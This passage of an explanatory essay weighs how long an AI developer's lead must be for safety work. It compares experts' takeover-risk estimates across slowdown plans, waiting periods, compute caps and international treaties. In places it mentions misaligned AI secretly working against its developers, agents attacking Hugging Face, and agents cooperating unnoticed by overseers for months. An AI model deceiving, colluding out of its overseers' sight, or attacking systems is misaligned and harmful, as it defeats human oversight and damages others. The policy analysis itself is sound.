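It also matters when the company finds out. If it discovers the mistake two months into the pause, it has used two and a half of its four months. If it keeps the one-month reserve, it has two weeks left for work that should have taken two more months. By then, the researchers may have found a serious fault but not know whether their repair works.

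A two-month error would not be unusual. In the spring of 2026, reasonable ways of converting the same 8-point gap into time gave estimates from four to seven months. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before any outside organization received it, so a rival relying only on public models could have misjudged Anthropic's position by six weeks.

The budget tightens quickly as the lead shrinks, because the delays and the reserve take a month and a half regardless of the lead's size. A company three months ahead has a month and a half for its pause, with no margin. With a lead of one month, the bottom of the roadmap's range, the reserve takes the whole month and leaves no time for a pause.

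A company that runs out of lead could stay paused and let its rival overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety, give the results to whoever is ahead, and show governments that its warnings are sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen think this option may look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt that a chief executive would agree to it. The likely excuse is that competitors would not use the safety methods properly, which might be true but is also convenient for the company to believe.

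### How much does a longer lead reduce the risk?

Greenblatt gave one of the few estimates of takeover risk for a specific lead time when he replied to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in early 2026. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he called an optimistic assumption, he thought the chance of AI takeover would be high, perhaps around 20%. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety. His overall estimate across all scenarios was around 40%. In his October 2025 ranking, he put the risk at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E.

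Greenblatt and Larsen are gloomier about Plan C in their joint roadmap, where they wrote that its resources are too small to make the outcome very safe and that misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely result. This is closer to Larsen's opinion than to Greenblatt's. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, put the chance of takeover in *AI 2040*'s version of Plan C at roughly 70%, while Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%.

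These people worked on the same scenario, so they had much the same information. They have no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate, and no tested formula for converting months of lead into a probability. They are estimating how quickly AI would improve once it automates research, whether methods that work on today's systems would work on far more capable ones, and how much trustworthy safety research AI could do in the time available.

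Greenblatt thinks that today's methods would very probably fail on AI that is vastly more capable than people, and that such AI could arrive soon after AI research is automated. As he understands it, the AI companies that think about this problem mainly hope that AI will automate safety research and so produce better methods in time. He thinks this could fail in various ways. If a company tries hard and has months of lead, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from AI systems that secretly work against it. More time gives researchers a better chance of finding such systems but doesn't guarantee that they will.

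Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about a short lead. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a July interview with him, reported that he thinks people can probably solve alignment, "but not in three months." For someone with this view, a lead of several years would greatly reduce the risk, while the difference between one month and three would matter little. A few extra months matter most if the problem is only slightly too hard for the time available. If alignment takes either two weeks or 20 years, a nine-month lead is little better than a three-month one.

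Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to *AI 2040*. His estimates assume people try each plan from early 2029. Hamamoto reported his estimates as chances of avoiding takeover, which the table converts to chances of takeover. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | What happens | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of AI takeover | Odds that the plan happens |
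|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI program and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows American companies by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month without regulation | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
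| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland's estimate of the risk falls as the time grows, but time cannot be the only reason. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet the estimate is 15 percentage points lower. Going from Plan C to C+ adds about five months and lowers the estimate by only 5 points. The large drop from Plan D to Plan C makes more sense if most of the benefit comes from having a leader that is willing to sacrifice something for safety.

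The longer plans also assume far more people and computing power. Lifland gave Plan D 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A a million. Plan A also has 200,000 times as much computing power for safety as Plan D. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a longer lead. A company given six years but keeping Plan D's budget and priorities might not be much safer.

Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Differences between published estimates support his caution about the figures. In *AI 2040*, even the most optimistic author put the chance of takeover in Plan A at 19%, more than twice the 7% that Greenblatt had given his own Plan A nine months earlier. The two plans differ in their details, and the estimates may rest on different assumptions about how well governments carry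 them out. The ranking is more believable than any single estimate, although the people who agree on it developed the plans together.

### Which plan do the authors expect?

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. According to Hamamoto, Larsen put it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. They disagree about how likely Plan D is to end in takeover. Greenblatt put the chance at 45% and Kokotajlo put it at 90%. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that losing control is more likely than not if the race continues.

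The authors recommend Plan A but consider it among the least likely plans, and none of the five gave it more than a 15% chance. Kokotajlo was slightly more hopeful in the July interview, where he gave Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance, as Rodriguez and Cox reported. On a Lawfare podcast about the plan, he explained why he had already changed his mind about how likely governments are to adopt it.

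The lead-time strategy corresponds to Plans B, C+ and C, in which someone gets ahead of a rival and uses part of the lead to work on safety. The lowest odds for these three plans add up to 26%, and the highest add up to 60%. So even people who have spent years on such plans are unsure whether anyone will carry one out.

Hamamoto compiled these odds by early October 2026, before Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland later estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His definition of Plan C requires the leading company to slow down by at least a month, so by his figures Anthropic would have to slow down at least ten times as much to move from Plan D to Plan C.

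## What is proposed if the lead is too short?

If a developer's lead is too short for its safety work, it has three main options. It can ask its government to hold foreign rivals back, persuade the other leading companies to slow down with it, or support an international agreement under which nobody needs a lead. Which of these would be enough depends on how long alignment takes. Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks the world needs many years. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, want governments to be prepared for alignment to take decades.

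### Widening the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues for a longer American lead by describing two imagined futures. In one, the United States has closed the routes by which Chinese developers get American chips and copy American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has nothing comparable to the newest American systems of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has left those routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

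To reach the first future, Anthropic wants more money for catching smugglers, tighter rules on chipmaking machines and their maintenance, and a law stating clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. It also asked for an end to renting restricted chips abroad, a loophole the Commerce Department closed in November.

The lower part of Anthropic's range is plausible. The company cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. By the lag formula, that advantage equals a lead of about 14 months if effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year (ln 11 ÷ ln 7.5 = 1.19 years), and under 11 months if it grows 15-fold. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which would push growth toward the higher figure and shorten the lead.

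If Chinese developers are level or close behind, Anthropic expects competition to lead companies in both countries to release models without proper testing, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

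The value of leading is the least supported part of this argument. Anthropic gives evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and hacking, which is a reason not to want China to lead, but much less evidence that an American lead would make American AI safer. The paper contains no estimate of how long alignment will take and no plan to slow down once the lead is secure. It calls instead for faster adoption of AI at home. The record of 2022 to 2026 also fits the argument badly. OpenAI announced no pause when it was about a year ahead, and both companies held back training when they were weeks apart. However, those were American companies reacting to the same scare, and a close race with China might have a different effect.

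Widening the lead could also intensify the race. A government that expects to stay two years behind has more reason to steal models, build its own chip industry and skip safety work. Anthropic replies that the contest already exists, and that "race" is a misleading word because there is no point at which one side wins for good. But if the contest never ends, the leader can never comfortably slow down to work on safety. OpenAI would also still be a few weeks behind Anthropic, however far behind China was.

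### Slowing down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not specify when those tools should be used.

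Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

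He still thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. But he wrote that if slowing down now gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and companies used that time to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

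His plan had three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to, was to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. A joint slowdown depends on such checks, because a company that can't tell whether its competitors are holding back has little reason to do so itself. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

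In November, Amodei turned part of this into an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training or release if the danger was too great. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

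### Who benefits from a slowdown?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture." The charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford and its competitors can't, or rules that preserve the companies' current ranking.

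Karpf had raised a related objection to the September essay from a different political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he wanted regulation. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei's wording partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage, which appeals most to a company that has an advantage. But several details of his outline are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor, with states mostly free to go further, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally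 ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also most restrict whoever has the strongest model. And a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. Karpf's objection applies mainly to voluntary pacing, and Amodei partly answers it by asking for a law.

Mowshowitz's own complaint is that Anthropic's general strategy has conflicting effects. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top," in which a company sets an example that others copy. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that staying ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate, so he doubts that better practices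 are worth the extra speed.

Amodei answers the objection that China would catch up during a slowdown by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy. Both replies are stronger for a modest slowdown than for a long one.

### How much time would a waiting period gain?

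A waiting period slows research by forcing researchers to use an older AI assistant, so a short wait has only a modest effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI help doubles the speed of research every six months. A company would then work at about 95% of the speed it could otherwise reach with a 14-day wait, 79% with a two-month wait (2<sup>−2/6</sup>), and 35% with a nine-month wait.

The AI Futures Project modeled Amodei's proposal in detail. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long the rule would delay superintelligence.

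| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays grow over time because each slower step also holds up the next one. They remain short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year before superintelligence, whereas Amodei had spoken of one or two years.

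Lifland thinks that keeping the experimental 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay to its pretraining run. His median estimate for the slowdown from the pretraining delay is two or three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. All these estimates come from one group's model and have wide margins of error, so their relative sizes are more useful than the exact numbers of days.

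An auditor could fairly easily check that a company waits before using a new model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact weights, whenever it saves a version it may want to use. For a fixed number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests, though the company could keep training it. The proposal allows training to continue because a pause would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let improved methods accumulate and then produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

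Limits on compute would gain more time. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor to check the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) by about a year. A cap works immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, as AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) would use both if politics allowed.

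In August, Lifland and colleagues had set out four rules for American companies, from the simplest to the hardest to enforce:

- A temporary halt to improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers.
- A minimum of, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so that they could not hide capability research in it. This would leave 5% for everything else.
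- A ban on using AI for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended.
- A limit on the risk a company may create, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The last rule would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even inefficient ones. But nobody can yet measure the risk reliably, and a hostile or incompetent government could misuse the power to judge it. The example limit is also high, since a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

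Larsen and Dean think that even the year gained by a compute cap would most likely be too little to prevent AI takeover, so they want to use it to arrange a longer slowdown. Lifland, disagreeing with Amodei, doubts that people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. He concludes that if many years are necessary and the American lead is much shorter, China probably has to slow down as well. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

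### Plan A: a slowdown that each side can inspect

The AI Futures Project describes such a deal in *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explained the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat:

1. The governments take joint control of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each shipment.
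2. They locate existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centers that the other side can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. Companies resume training below a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.

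Research is also open, so that each country can see what the other's companies are working on. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centers, with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. People hand over some authority to the systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned.

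The AI Futures Project calculated that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is one reason to finish the safety work within a decade or two. Another is that treaties can fail. The American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran collapsed much sooner. AI also becomes cheaper to train every year, so a deal that relies on monitoring large data centers gradually stops working.

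Many critics think neither government would sign. Alexander thinks China might, because it shares some of the same fears and an enforced tie is better than losing. If so, an American lead is useful as a bargaining chip, and the United States should make the offer while it is still ahead. But the United States would have to give up its lead, so American leaders would sign only if they feared the technology more than they feared China.

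Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, worries that if the deal collapses after both countries have built huge numbers of data centers for alignment work, the race would restart with far more computing power than before. *AI 2040* proposes that each country build its new data centers where its rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The owner would destroy its computers before letting the other side take them, so neither would gain by breaking the deal. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes a reader, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting this. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money was good enough.

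The most basic disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligent AI would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is likely to come soon, but he agrees that people who don't should oppose Plan A, since it would impose large burdens to prevent something they don't expect soon.

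### Plan S: a halt that could last decades

Plan S, short for "shut it all down," would stop progress toward superintelligence instead of managing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal with China alone might gain a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. They therefore want a coalition, led by the United States and China, that enforces the halt everywhere.

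The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for any run above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, because better methods would defeat a limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2), a run at the lower limit could do what a run at the upper limit does now. A single breakthrough could reduce the computation needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language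 models, reduced it about sevenfold.

A secret research project is harder to detect than a secret data center. The treaty relies on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country refused to join, the coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

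The halt would last until alignment researchers had a record of several years' success and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They don't want to rely on AI to shorten the work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough may be misaligned.

They also reject the advice to save a lead and use it late. Once a company has trained an AI that can do most AI research, limiting large training runs is no longer enough, because that AI could find methods that need fewer chips. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models too. Plan C treats the months just before the handoff as the most valuable time for safety work, but on this view the last good moment to stop comes before those months.

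Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that superintelligence would be worse, since one to ten people might control it. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, but consider this worthwhile because an American superintelligence and a rival's would be similarly dangerous.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but expects that a complete halt would break down, perhaps within about ten years, and that another race would follow. Nate Soares of MIRI expects Plan A to fail because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S. The choice between the plans depends mainly on how long a deal can last and on whether more capable AI would help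 or mislead the people studying it.

There may not be time to prepare either. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. Plan A's monitoring equipment alone would take one or two years to develop, so a year gained by capping compute could decide whether inspectors are ready in time, even if it is far too short to solve alignment.

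### Have people given up on the lead?

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of essays by an AI safety researcher, reassessed the field's 2024 plan. That plan relied mainly on companies' promises to stop, with a long lead as a distant second choice.

Most of the researcher's reasons for becoming more pessimistic have little to do with how far ahead anyone is. Companies' voluntary commitments had turned out weaker than hoped. AI had advanced quickly enough that nearly complete automation of coding by 2028 was a real possibility, and the more ambitious alignment research had mostly not paid off. The US government openly opposed "AI safety" and had antagonized allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. The researcher also judged that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent. A plan to help one careful company win would require that concentration, but having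 so much of the talent at one company leaves few people outside it to notice if it is wrong or reasoning from self-interest.

The answer to the title's question was still no. The public wanted slower AI development, and models like Claude Mythos Preview had made the dangers concrete. Simple, practical alignment methods had also kept working for longer than some people expected. This last point has looked weaker since the summer, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had been cooperating unnoticed for months.

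The researcher was also more hopeful about the lead itself. In 2024, many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with companies that had much more computing power, let alone hold a lead of six months to a year on the way to superintelligence. By 2026 its best models were level with OpenAI's, and *Have we already lost?* called plans that depend on such a lead "substantially more plausible" than before. These plans had been the second choice after binding promises to stop, which now looked less plausible. But keeping up with OpenAI is much easier than getting six months ahead of it, and at the end of August Anthropic's public models were only about three weeks ahead.
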